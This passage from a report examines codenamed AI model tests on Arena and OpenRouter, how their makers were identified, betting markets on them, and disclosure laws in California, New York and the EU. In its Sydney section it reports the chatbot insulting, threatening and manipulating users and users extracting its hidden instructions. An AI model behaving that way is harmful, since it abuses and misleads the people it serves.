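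Arena could remove the luck completely by counting only votes cast after a model's release. It made a similar change in July 2026, when it updated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards to include only votes from 1 July onwards, though it gave no reason in the changelog.

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still doesn't limit how many private versions developers can test or require them to disclose the number. It addresses the Llama 4 problem more clearly. If a company announces an early release on Arena and then publishes a different model, the site removes the score until it can test the published model.

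In May 2025, LMArena promised to publish all the votes behind its public leaderboard, starting that July. Under its current policy, it promises to publish only "portions" of its data. Even a complete record of the public votes would not show how many private versions a company had tried first.

Arena now has a commercial reason not to publish private test results. According to the investment research firm Sacra, Arena sells evaluations that let AI companies test models on its users before release. A company that pays for early feedback is unlikely to want every result published.

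### Judging an unnamed model that looks strong

Visitors to Arena also select among models, because they notice the winners, as spectators on a Go server do. Suppose all 78 unreleased models in the study's count were exactly as good as the best public model, and one person compared each of them with that model on 20 prompts. A model that won at least 15 of the 20 would look like a clear advance. Each model would have only a 2% chance of doing this, but the chance that at least one of the 78 did would be 80%, so somebody would probably have announced a capability jump that hadn't happened.

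The remedy, as with the leaderboard, is to test the model again on new prompts and ignore the results that drew attention to it. This is often practical because Arena shows some unreleased models very frequently. On 31 January 2025, Google's "enigma" appeared in 52 of the 152 battles that the study's script opened, so anyone who wanted to try it again would have seen it in about one of every three battles.

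Even a model that does well on a second test may never be released. Meta launched Llama 4 in two versions, so at least 25 of its 27 private models were not the ones it launched. Some may have been experiments with tone or training data. A visitor who recognised one of them as a Llama would have known that Meta was preparing a new model, but could easily have been wrong about how good the released model would be.

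When several strong models from one company appear within days, they may also be sister versions and not a sign of rapid progress. An experimental Gemini model took first place on Arena on 14 November 2024, a new GPT-4o replaced it on 20 November, and another Gemini retook first place for Google a day later. *The Leaderboard Illusion* argues that Google was unlikely to have developed a new model in that week and was probably testing several at once. Outsiders can sometimes identify such groups before a release by their codenames, such as unicorn-engine-1 to unicorn-engine-7. The more sister versions a model has, the less surprising it is that one of them scored well.

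## Dates: how much warning anonymous tests gave

Identifying an unnamed model is most useful well before the developer announces it. The table gives the dates for nine tests from the earlier sections and for one more, GPT-4 inside Microsoft's search engine Bing. A guess counts as well-founded if it named the right maker and rested on evidence others could check.

| System | First known appearance | Well-founded guess | Confirmation | Release | Days from appearance to confirmation |
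|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Master (AlphaGo) | 29 Dec 2016 | none | 4 Jan 2017 | never | 6 |
| AlphaStar | 22 Jul 2019 | 28 Jul 2019 | 30 Oct 2019 | never | 100 |
| Cicero | 19 Aug 2022 | none | 22 Nov 2022 | 22 Nov 2022 (code) | 95 |
| GPT-4 in Bing | 23 Nov 2022 | mid-Feb 2023 | 14 Mar 2023 | 14 Mar 2023 | 111 |
| gpt2-chatbot | 27 Apr 2024 | 7 May 2024 | 13 May 2024 | 13 May 2024 | 16 |
| Quasar Alpha | 3 Apr 2025 | unknown | 14 Apr 2025 | 14 Apr 2025 | 11 |
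| Pony Alpha | 6 Feb 2026 | 8 Feb 2026 | Feb 2026 | Feb 2026 | at most 22 |
| Hunter Alpha | Mar 2026 | unknown | about 8 days later | unknown | about 8 |
| Ox Alpha | 20 Aug 2026 | 21 Aug 2026 | 26 Aug 2026 | 26 Aug 2026 | 6 |
| Union Alpha | 16 Sep 2026 | none known | date unknown | unknown | unknown |

Players knew in advance that DeepMind had made AlphaStar, so the guess in that row is the discovery of its accounts.

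For the five language models from gpt2-chatbot to Ox Alpha, the maker came forward within about three weeks. A good guess preceded the maker's confirmation by only six days for gpt2-chatbot and five for Ox Alpha. Counting from Axios's report, which called OpenAI the likely maker of gpt2-chatbot by 2 May, would give more warning, but that report relied on clues in the model's answers that a rival's model could have shared.

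Academic publishing accounts for much of the long gaps for AlphaStar and Cicero. Nature received DeepMind's paper two months before publishing it, and Cicero had played its last league game 40 days before Meta announced the result. A company with a model to sell has reason to be quicker. 张 reported that Z.ai planned only a week of free use for Ox Alpha and identified the model as its own on the sixth day.

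These gaps don't show how long a developer already had its system. The date training ended is known only for GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in August 2022, about three months before the first known user complaint and seven months before the confirmation.

### GPT-4 as "Sydney"

Microsoft began testing a Bing chatbot codenamed Sydney in India in late 2020. Some users in India and China spotted it in the first half of 2021, according to an article in The Verge that Slashdot's *Microsoft Has Been Secretly Testing Its Bing Chatbot 'Sydney' For Years* quotes. The chat carried a notice that it was experimental and AI-powered, so users knew that they were talking to a machine and whose website it was on, but not which model wrote the answers.

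Microsoft changed that model during the tests. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Bing, later wrote on Twitter that the first version used Turing-Megatron, an earlier language model. In the summer of 2022, OpenAI shared its next model, which Microsoft's *Building the New Bing* called "game-changing" and much more powerful than GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT. The Verge's sources said Sydney showed far less personality until late that year.

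On 23 November 2022, a user in India complained on a Microsoft support forum that the chatbot was misbehaving. It had called her "irrelevant and doomed", according to Matsakis's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* (2023). When asked how to give feedback, the chatbot answered that it was "perfect and superior", according to The Star's *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose* (2023). The customer service representative who replied did not understand the problem and asked whether it had to do with Bing.

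OpenAI launched ChatGPT a week later, and Microsoft opened a preview of the new Bing on 7 February 2023. Within ten days, Bing's chatbot had threatened several users and declared its love for a New York Times columnist. People then looked for earlier cases. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*, Ben Schmidt, of the company Nomic, was the first to post about the Indian complaint. Willison (2023) shared the complaint on 20 February in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, 89 days after the user had written it, and noted that the chatbot had argued with her just as the new Bing was arguing with people.

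It took much longer to learn whether the Indian tests had used GPT-4. In February 2023, Microsoft mentioned only "earlier models" that it had begun testing in India in 2020. Insiders later gave a different account. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the journalist Keach Hagey, says Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without approval from the safety committee it shared with OpenAI. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises a New Yorker investigation of April 2026, dates the tests to 2022 and says Microsoft first denied using GPT-4 in them, then confirmed it.

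None of these accounts directly connects the 23 November complaint to GPT-4, but the user was probably using GPT-4. The date fits, and the behaviour was far more like the February preview's than the bland early Sydney's. If she was using a different model, the first public sign of GPT-4 was the February preview, and the warning time falls from 111 days to 35.

### What outsiders could have read from it

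Anyone who read the complaint in November could have learned that Microsoft was testing a chatbot that could sustain a long, fluent and hostile argument, which was unusual before ChatGPT. But the post recorded only insults and no attempts at difficult tasks, so readers couldn't judge the model's ability from it, and nothing in it suggested a link to OpenAI.

Few people saw the post, which was on a support forum and misspelt the name as "Sidney" in its title. The tests ran mostly in India and Indonesia, far from the American commentators who followed language models most closely. Parakhin wrote in February that Sydney had run "in several markets for a year with no one complaining", but later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. Outsiders were unlikely to find a complaint that the company running the test had overlooked. Even at OpenAI, the board member Tasha McCauley heard of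 the Indian test only informally, after a board meeting.

The old codename also helped hide the new model. On Arena, users can tell from an unfamiliar name that there is something new to try. Sydney had been answering people since 2020, so nobody had a reason to look again when the name came up.

The evidence was much better by February 2023, but inside information had come first. On 1 February, Albergotti (2023) reported in *ChatGPT is about to get even better and Microsoft’s Bing could win* that Bing would adopt GPT-4 within weeks, citing people familiar with the plans. Later guesses that Bing ran on GPT-4 were therefore not fully independent. For example, *Bing chat is the AI fire alarm* argued that Bing must have a better model than ChatGPT because it wrote much better, but also relied on rumours that GPT-4 was due early that year.

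The writer Gwern gave a more detailed explanation of why Sydney behaved so differently from ChatGPT in a comment on the LessWrong forum post *Bing chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned*. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with human feedback, a stage that uses people's ratings of answers to shape the model's behaviour. Gwern proposed that Sydney was a GPT-4 model that had not gone through this stage and had instead been hurriedly trained on sample conversations. This would explain both its ability and its hostile replies.

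Sydney's ability was hard to judge because a good answer might have come from a web search. Microsoft's Prometheus system generated Bing queries and fed the results to the model. Gwern looked for cases where searching would not help. In one, Sydney decoded a scrambled riddle and named three celebrities whose first names began with C. Any large model should have known such famous people, so the impressive part was the decoding and reasoning. Another member replied that ChatGPT could sometimes solve the riddle too, though in one attempt it misread "celebrities" as "celeries". Showing that Sydney was better would have required giving both chatbots the riddle many times and counting the successes.

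Gwern also dismissed the hidden instructions that users had extracted from Sydney as evidence of which model it was. If they named GPT-4, he argued, the chatbot might have made the same plausible guess as everyone else. An anonymous informant then told him that the model was not GPT-4. Meanwhile, Parakhin was saying publicly that Bing used OpenAI's best model so far, which hinted that it was. The model turned out to be GPT-4, as Gwern had inferred.

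Microsoft confirmed on 14 March, the day OpenAI released GPT-4, that the new Bing had been using an early version for five weeks. Virtualization Review's *GPT-4, Powering New Bing, 'Surpasses ChatGPT in Its Advanced Reasoning Capabilities'* (2023) reported that Microsoft had customised the model for search. GeekWire's *Microsoft confirms Bing’s AI-powered search chatbot is running on OpenAI’s new GPT-4* said people had already "largely assumed" that Bing was using GPT-4. Outsiders had used about a month of the 111 days of warning.

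### Betting on unnamed models

A few testers have turned such signs into dated forecasts, as davedean did with Pony Alpha. On the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket, traders can bet on dated forecasts by buying a contract that pays one dollar if a given company has the best AI model on a given date. A price of 40 cents implies a roughly 40% chance.

These markets grew quickly. Raab (2025) reported that trading on AI questions had reached about $20 million in August 2025. One Polymarket question, on whether Google would have the best model at the end of that year, drew $6 million and 12,396 traders, according to Struct's *Which company has best AI model end of 2025*.

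Kalshi and Polymarket both used Arena's leaderboard to decide who had won, which limits what a trader can gain from spotting an unnamed model. The leaderboard leaves out unreleased models, so a company can win only if it releases its model in time and is first on the chosen day. Tie rules can also decide a close race. Kalshi counted a tie as a loss, according to PYMNTS's *AI Model Betting Is the New Fantasy Football*, while Polymarket gave the win to the company whose name came first alphabetically.

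Some invented numbers show how much attribution would be worth. Suppose a contract on company A costs 40 cents, and a strong unnamed model appears that must belong to A or to its rival B. Its maker has a 60% chance of releasing it before the deadline. If A releases it, A's chance of finishing first rises to 80%. If B does, A's chance falls to 15%. Without a release, it stays at 40%. The contract is then worth

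- if the model is A's: 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.64
- if the model is B's: 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.25

A trader who thinks the model is 70% likely to be A's should value the contract at 0.7 × 0.64 + 0.3 × 0.25, or about 52 cents. Noticing the model therefore raises this trader's valuation by 12 cents. Proof of who made it would raise the valuation by another 12 cents or lower it by 27, so a tokeniser test could be worth more than the first sighting.

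There is little documentation of how prices actually moved when particular codenames appeared, so it is unclear whether traders read the signs correctly. The clearest account of a winning bet concerns a model that already had a name. Raab described how Foster McCoy, a 27-year-old day trader, made $10,000 in a few hours in early August 2025 by betting against GPT-5. McCoy had noticed that other people were misreading a ranking site that seemed to favour the model.

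A trader could also have identified GPT-5 correctly during testing and still lost money. Someone who recognised its test version, "summit", as a strong new OpenAI model might have bet on OpenAI to lead at the end of the year. But PYMNTS found Gemini 2.5 Pro slightly ahead of GPT-5 later in August, and Orrery's *The market moved* shows a contract on Google for 31 December priced at 100 cents, which suggests that Google won.

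Prices would also be hard to interpret because some people know more than the public. Both the developer and Arena see a model's private rating. It would be reasonable to suspect inside knowledge if a price jumped before any public trace of a model appeared, but not if it jumped just after somebody published token counts. Inside knowledge and public evidence can also mix, as they did with GPT-4, when a reporter's sources supplied the name two weeks before outsiders argued for it from the chatbot's behaviour.

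Traders could in principle use the stock market as well. Z.ai had been listed since January 2026, and 张 reported that the company would publish its first detailed results on the Monday after it claimed Ox Alpha. Ben Davis's tests had linked the model to Z.ai five days before the claim. An investor who believed the tests could have acted on public evidence alone, though one cheap model might not have changed the company's value much.

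### Systems that never appeared unnamed

Anonymous tests give warning only if a developer tests its new system in public, and some never do. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems, as Retraction Watch reported that month in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. No codenamed test of that model is known, so someone who watched only Arena and OpenRouter would have had no warning of it.

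AlphaGo Zero is an older example. It was stronger than Master, but the public learned of it from DeepMind's paper rather than from an anonymous account on the Go servers. There were also no public signs of GPT-4 between August 2022 and the complaint in November.

How much reassurance should an outsider take from seeing no strong unnamed model? Let p be the chance, before looking, that some developer has a much stronger system than any it has released. Let t be the chance that such a system would appear in a public test and that people would notice it. If false alarms are ignored, the chance that a hidden system exists when nobody has seen one is

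P(hidden | nothing seen) = p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

If p is 50%, seeing no anonymous test lowers the chance to 9% when t is 90%, but only to 41% when t is 30%.

The value of t depends on what the system is for. Companies use Arena and OpenRouter to prepare models for sale, so a cheap coding model is quite likely to appear there. A laboratory that keeps a model for its own research doesn't need to attract customers or set a price for it. For such models, t may be close to zero, and outsiders can infer almost nothing from an absence of anonymous entries.

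### What the table leaves out

Every system in the table now has a known maker. This includes Union Alpha, which OpenRouter lists as a model from the company Unbiased, although the date of that identification is unknown. In most cases, the makers identified themselves. If Meta had never published its results, Cicero would still look like an ordinary member of a Diplomacy league. Other companies may have run similar tests and not disclosed them because they found nothing worth publishing. The table can't include those tests, so it makes anonymous tests look easier to detect than they are.

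Leaving out unclaimed models makes the typical gap look too short. Big Pickle's gap had reached about nine months by late August 2026 and was still growing. For the five language models since 2024 whose gap is known, the average is at most 13 days. Including Big Pickle's gap up to late August raises the average above 50 days. Many of the private variants on Arena will never have a confirmation date.

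The column of guesses has the opposite fault, because it lists only people who turned out to be right. Many others named the wrong company, including those who took Hunter Alpha for a DeepSeek model. An outsider reading the guesses as they arrived would not have had this list to show which ones were right.

The dates in the first column depend on what people wrote down and kept. Microsoft may have put GPT-4 into Bing weeks before 23 November 2022, in conversations that left no public trace. The forum that hosted the complaint from that day has since gone offline, and Willison now points readers to an archived copy.

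## Rules: what platforms and laws require to be disclosed

In almost every case so far, outsiders learned for certain who had made an unnamed system only when its maker chose to confirm it. Whether the maker had to disclose this sooner depends partly on what the system's testers had agreed to, and partly on laws, most of which took effect after the best-known tests ended.

### Who agreed to what

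Master's opponents agreed to play a stranger and could refuse a game, but they had no chance to decide whether to test a company's prototype.

StarCraft players did have that chance. Blizzard asked them for permission through a pop-up window and let them change their answer at any time from the match menu. It told them that DeepMind would not train AlphaStar on their games but would study the replays and publish them. It also gave an email address for questions about personal data. Players gave permission once for any match they might play against AlphaStar, because if Blizzard had asked before each one, the trial would no longer have been blind. Cicero's opponents had less say, since they had seen only a general notice about AI on the website.

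People who try a codenamed chatbot choose to do so. LMArena told its users that AI companies already test many variations of a model privately, and that codenamed models let the public take part in the testing.

A software developer who connects a program to a stealth model on OpenRouter accepts the terms for the program's users and customers as well, and promises to have every permission needed to pass on their text. Those customers may never learn that the program uses a stealth model. OpenRouter also forbids using stealth models on behalf of third parties unless the terms expressly allow it, so it is unclear how far a developer may build one into a public product.

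### Who keeps the prompts

For ordinary models, OpenRouter stores technical details of each request, such as token counts and delays, but not the text. It samples a small number of prompts to see what people use models for. Users can tell OpenRouter not to send their prompts to companies that train on them.

OpenRouter has separate terms for stealth models, last updated on 14 September 2026. Each listing must state whether the provider will train on users' text. If it will, the provider keeps full logs, and users give OpenRouter a permanent licence that they can't revoke. The provider may use the text only to train, evaluate and improve that stealth model.

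The provider sees a scrambled code instead of the user's name, and OpenRouter forbids the provider from identifying the user. But the provider still receives the whole prompt, including any names or personal details in it. The terms tell users not to submit health or financial information, or anything about children under 13.

These terms also affect testers who try to identify stealth models. They prohibit reverse engineering a model to get its source code, which probably doesn't cover token counting, since token counts reveal no source code. A vaguer rule prohibits publishing "confidential technical information regarding the performance" of a model. A benchmark score seems hard to call confidential when anyone can run the benchmark, but a provider that disliked a score would not have to prove it was confidential, because OpenRouter may cut off a user's access whenever a stealth provider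 asks it to.

Arena's promises about data have become less specific. In 2024, LMSYS limited what a developer could receive and said it would later release the same data to the public, labelling the model "anonymous" if it had never reached the leaderboard. Arena now says it uses software to remove personal and sensitive details from conversations, then shares them with the developers of unreleased models to help improve those models. The policy does not limit how much data Arena shares or how long developers may keep it.

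Platforms can make different promises about how the same model's provider handles user data. According to OpenRouter's page for Ox Alpha, the provider kept prompts and answers but did not train on them, while OpenCode advertised that its unnamed provider kept nothing, as Riley reported. Both statements could have been true if the provider treated requests from the two platforms differently, but users had no way to check.

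OpenCode made a similar promise for Union Alpha and added that the provider would not train on users' data, according to Wallstreetcn's *神秘模型 Union Alpha 突袭*. OpenRouter's terms from two days before Union Alpha's launch allowed a provider to do both if the listing disclosed the training.

For some users, the identity of Ox Alpha's maker mattered as much as its data terms, although Constantin (2026), in *A free AI model is winning over developers*, argued that the data terms were more useful to know. In January 2025 the US government had put the maker, Z.ai, on the Entity List under its former name, Zhipu AI. The list restricts exports to the organisations it names. An American company that gave Ox Alpha its private source code was sending it to a listed firm, and Z.ai took six days to confirm that it had made the model.

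### Which models the laws cover

Several new laws require AI developers to publish information about their models, but most apply only above a certain amount of training computation. A common rule of thumb for the number of operations, C, is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in its training text. Ox Alpha used 18 billion weights per token, so each token of training took about 108 billion operations. Dividing a law's threshold by that figure gives the amount of text that would have brought Ox Alpha under the law. The European thresholds here are those in guidance from the law firm Freshfields.

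| Rule | Applies from | Threshold (operations) | Text Ox Alpha would have needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 10²³ | 0.9 trillion tokens |
| EU extra duties for models with "systemic risk" | 2 August 2025 | 10²⁵ | 93 trillion tokens |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 10²⁶ | 930 trillion tokens |
| EU duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 | none | – |
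| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 10²⁶ | 930 trillion tokens |

Developers usually train large language models on tens of trillions of tokens. Ox Alpha was therefore almost certainly large enough to fall under the first European rule and far too small to fall under the American ones, even allowing for later stages of training. Z.ai would not have had to file a report on it with California even if it had launched the model in the ordinary way. The largest models from the leading American laboratories are much more likely to cross the American threshold.

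### California and New York: does a test count as deployment?

SB 53 was the first enforceable American framework for the most advanced AI systems, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. The law requires developers to publish a "transparency report" before or when they deploy a new frontier model, giving its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

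Whether a codenamed test needs a report under California's SB 53 depends on how the law defines "deploy". *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's unofficial copy of the law, defines deploying as giving outsiders a model that they can use, change, copy or build into other programs. The definition excludes making the model available "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it.

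An Arena test fits this exclusion well, because the site exists to compare models. If such tests counted as deployment, a company that entered 27 substantially different versions, as Meta did before Llama 4, might have to publish 27 reports, mostly about models it would never release.

A stealth model on OpenRouter is harder to classify because the definition does not specify whose purpose matters. The developer may want an evaluation, but the users want their work done, and some process enormous amounts of text. The developer may also mainly want publicity, which is neither development nor evaluation.

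The data terms could also affect a developer's case for not publishing a report. A provider that keeps and studies prompts has a good argument that it is evaluating its model. A provider that promises to keep nothing can still measure speed and errors and read what people write about the model online, but it learns much less from each conversation. That promise best protects users' privacy, but it weakens the developer's case.

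Even if a test counts as deployment, the developer might be able to avoid disclosing the model's codename. The law requires the developer to publish the report on its own website, but the report does not have to list the names the model uses elsewhere. In practice, outsiders could easily guess the codename if the report described a new model that nobody could find under its own name.

Some duties don't depend on deployment. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Large developers must also regularly send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. A public test that doesn't count as deployment requires no public report, and the summaries may not cover it either, because it is hard to call a test internal use when thousands of strangers are using the model. The public can't obtain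 the incident reports or risk summaries through public records requests, because the law exempts both.

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026).

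The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's definition of "deploy" word for word, including the exclusion, so it leaves the same doubt about stealth models. It sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. It also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without first filing a statement of their identity, owners and contacts. The filing requirement will apply during a codenamed test, but the state will publish only a list of companies, which won't help anyone match a company to a codename.

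### Europe: is a codenamed model on the market?

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer's duties depend on whether it has "placed" a general-purpose model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The European Commission's *General FAQ* includes making a model available through a programming interface, a cloud service or another company's application. A free stealth model that Europeans can reach through OpenRouter seems to qualify, and the Act has no exclusion like California's for models released mainly for evaluation.

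The Act excludes testing before a model reaches the market, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) note that this exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A test in which strangers use a model for their own work very likely counts as real-world testing.

The developer's best counterargument is that it is not a provider, which the Act defines as someone who places a model on the market "under its own name or trademark". A stealth developer uses neither, unless the codename counts as a trademark. Read literally, the definition would let any company avoid the rules by withholding its name. A regulator is unlikely to accept that reading, but the definition does not clearly rule it out.

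If the rules apply, the developer must meet transparency and copyright duties, and providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. One duty is to publish a summary of the model's training content, which would be difficult to do anonymously. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, 18 days before Ox Alpha appeared. The tests of gpt2-chatbot and Quasar Alpha ended before the duties began.

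### Would Master have to say it was a machine?

Article 50 of the AI Act separately requires telling people that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. It is obvious on Arena and OpenRouter, so the requirement adds little there. It matters much more for a test like Master's, where opponents could think they were facing a human.

The European Commission's non-binding guidelines say that an interaction can consist of actions as well as words. If a company repeated the Master test today on a Go server with European players, the games would fit that description, because each side responds to the other's moves.

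Aja Huang entered Master's moves by hand, which complicates how the duty would apply to its games. The duty covers only direct interaction with an AI, and the guidelines exclude cases where a person uses an AI tool to help them communicate with someone else. But under the guidelines, companies should not use human involvement to get around the rule. An AI's output is exempt only if a human has properly reviewed it and is the main party to the exchange. Huang copied the program's moves without reviewing them, so his presence probably would not have removed the duty.

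DeepMind would have had a better defence in the Act's exclusion for systems that a developer builds and puts into service solely for scientific research. Under the guidelines, for example, researchers testing whether people can tell an AI from a human in a spoken conversation don't have to disclose the AI to participants. The exclusion would probably cover a trial like Cicero's or AlphaStar's, which ended in a scientific paper, but it would not cover a company's test of a product it planned to sell.

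Article 50 is mostly about disclosing whether a participant is a machine, with little about who built it. Under the guidelines, an AI agent, which carries out tasks for someone, should also disclose who it is acting for. If a Go program counted as an agent playing for its developer, its opponents would learn the developer's name. But a stealth model that books a table or answers emails is acting for its user, so it would have to name the user, not its developer.

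### Testing before publishing safety results

OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-4o in August 2024, about three months after it finished testing the model on Arena. It released GPT-4.1, the model behind Quasar Alpha, without a separate safety report. People who used either model during its anonymous test therefore had no published safety assessment to read. Union Alpha launched without benchmark results or any account of how its developer trained it, according to Wallstreetcn. It is unclear whether any developer has published a safety assessment under a codename during a test.

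Developers have a reasonable case for testing first. A full report on every variant would take a lot of work, and most variants never reach the public. A report under the company's name would also bring back the bias the test is meant to avoid. Wallstreetcn notes that Ox Alpha's users judged it without knowing which country it came from, which may have mattered as much to Z.ai as hiding the company's name. Early testing can also reveal faults while there is still time to fix them. The complaint about Sydney in November 2022 described the same hostile behaviour that embarrassed Microsoft three months later, although the company did not act on it in time.

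These arguments are strongest for short tests in which people compare answers and then leave, and weaker when a developer offers a model free for a week and encourages people to use it on real projects. Such a model can do most of the good or harm that a released one can, but its users don't know whether anyone has checked it for dangerous abilities. They also can't look up how the company has treated customers' data before, or hold the company directly to its promises.

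Regulators could know more than the public about an anonymous test. California already receives confidential summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models, and it could ask for the same before a large public test without revealing the developer's name to the people voting in it. Developers could also publish safety results under the model's codename. HappyHorse had a public score on Video Arena while its maker was still unknown, and a safety result would reveal no more about the developer than that score did.
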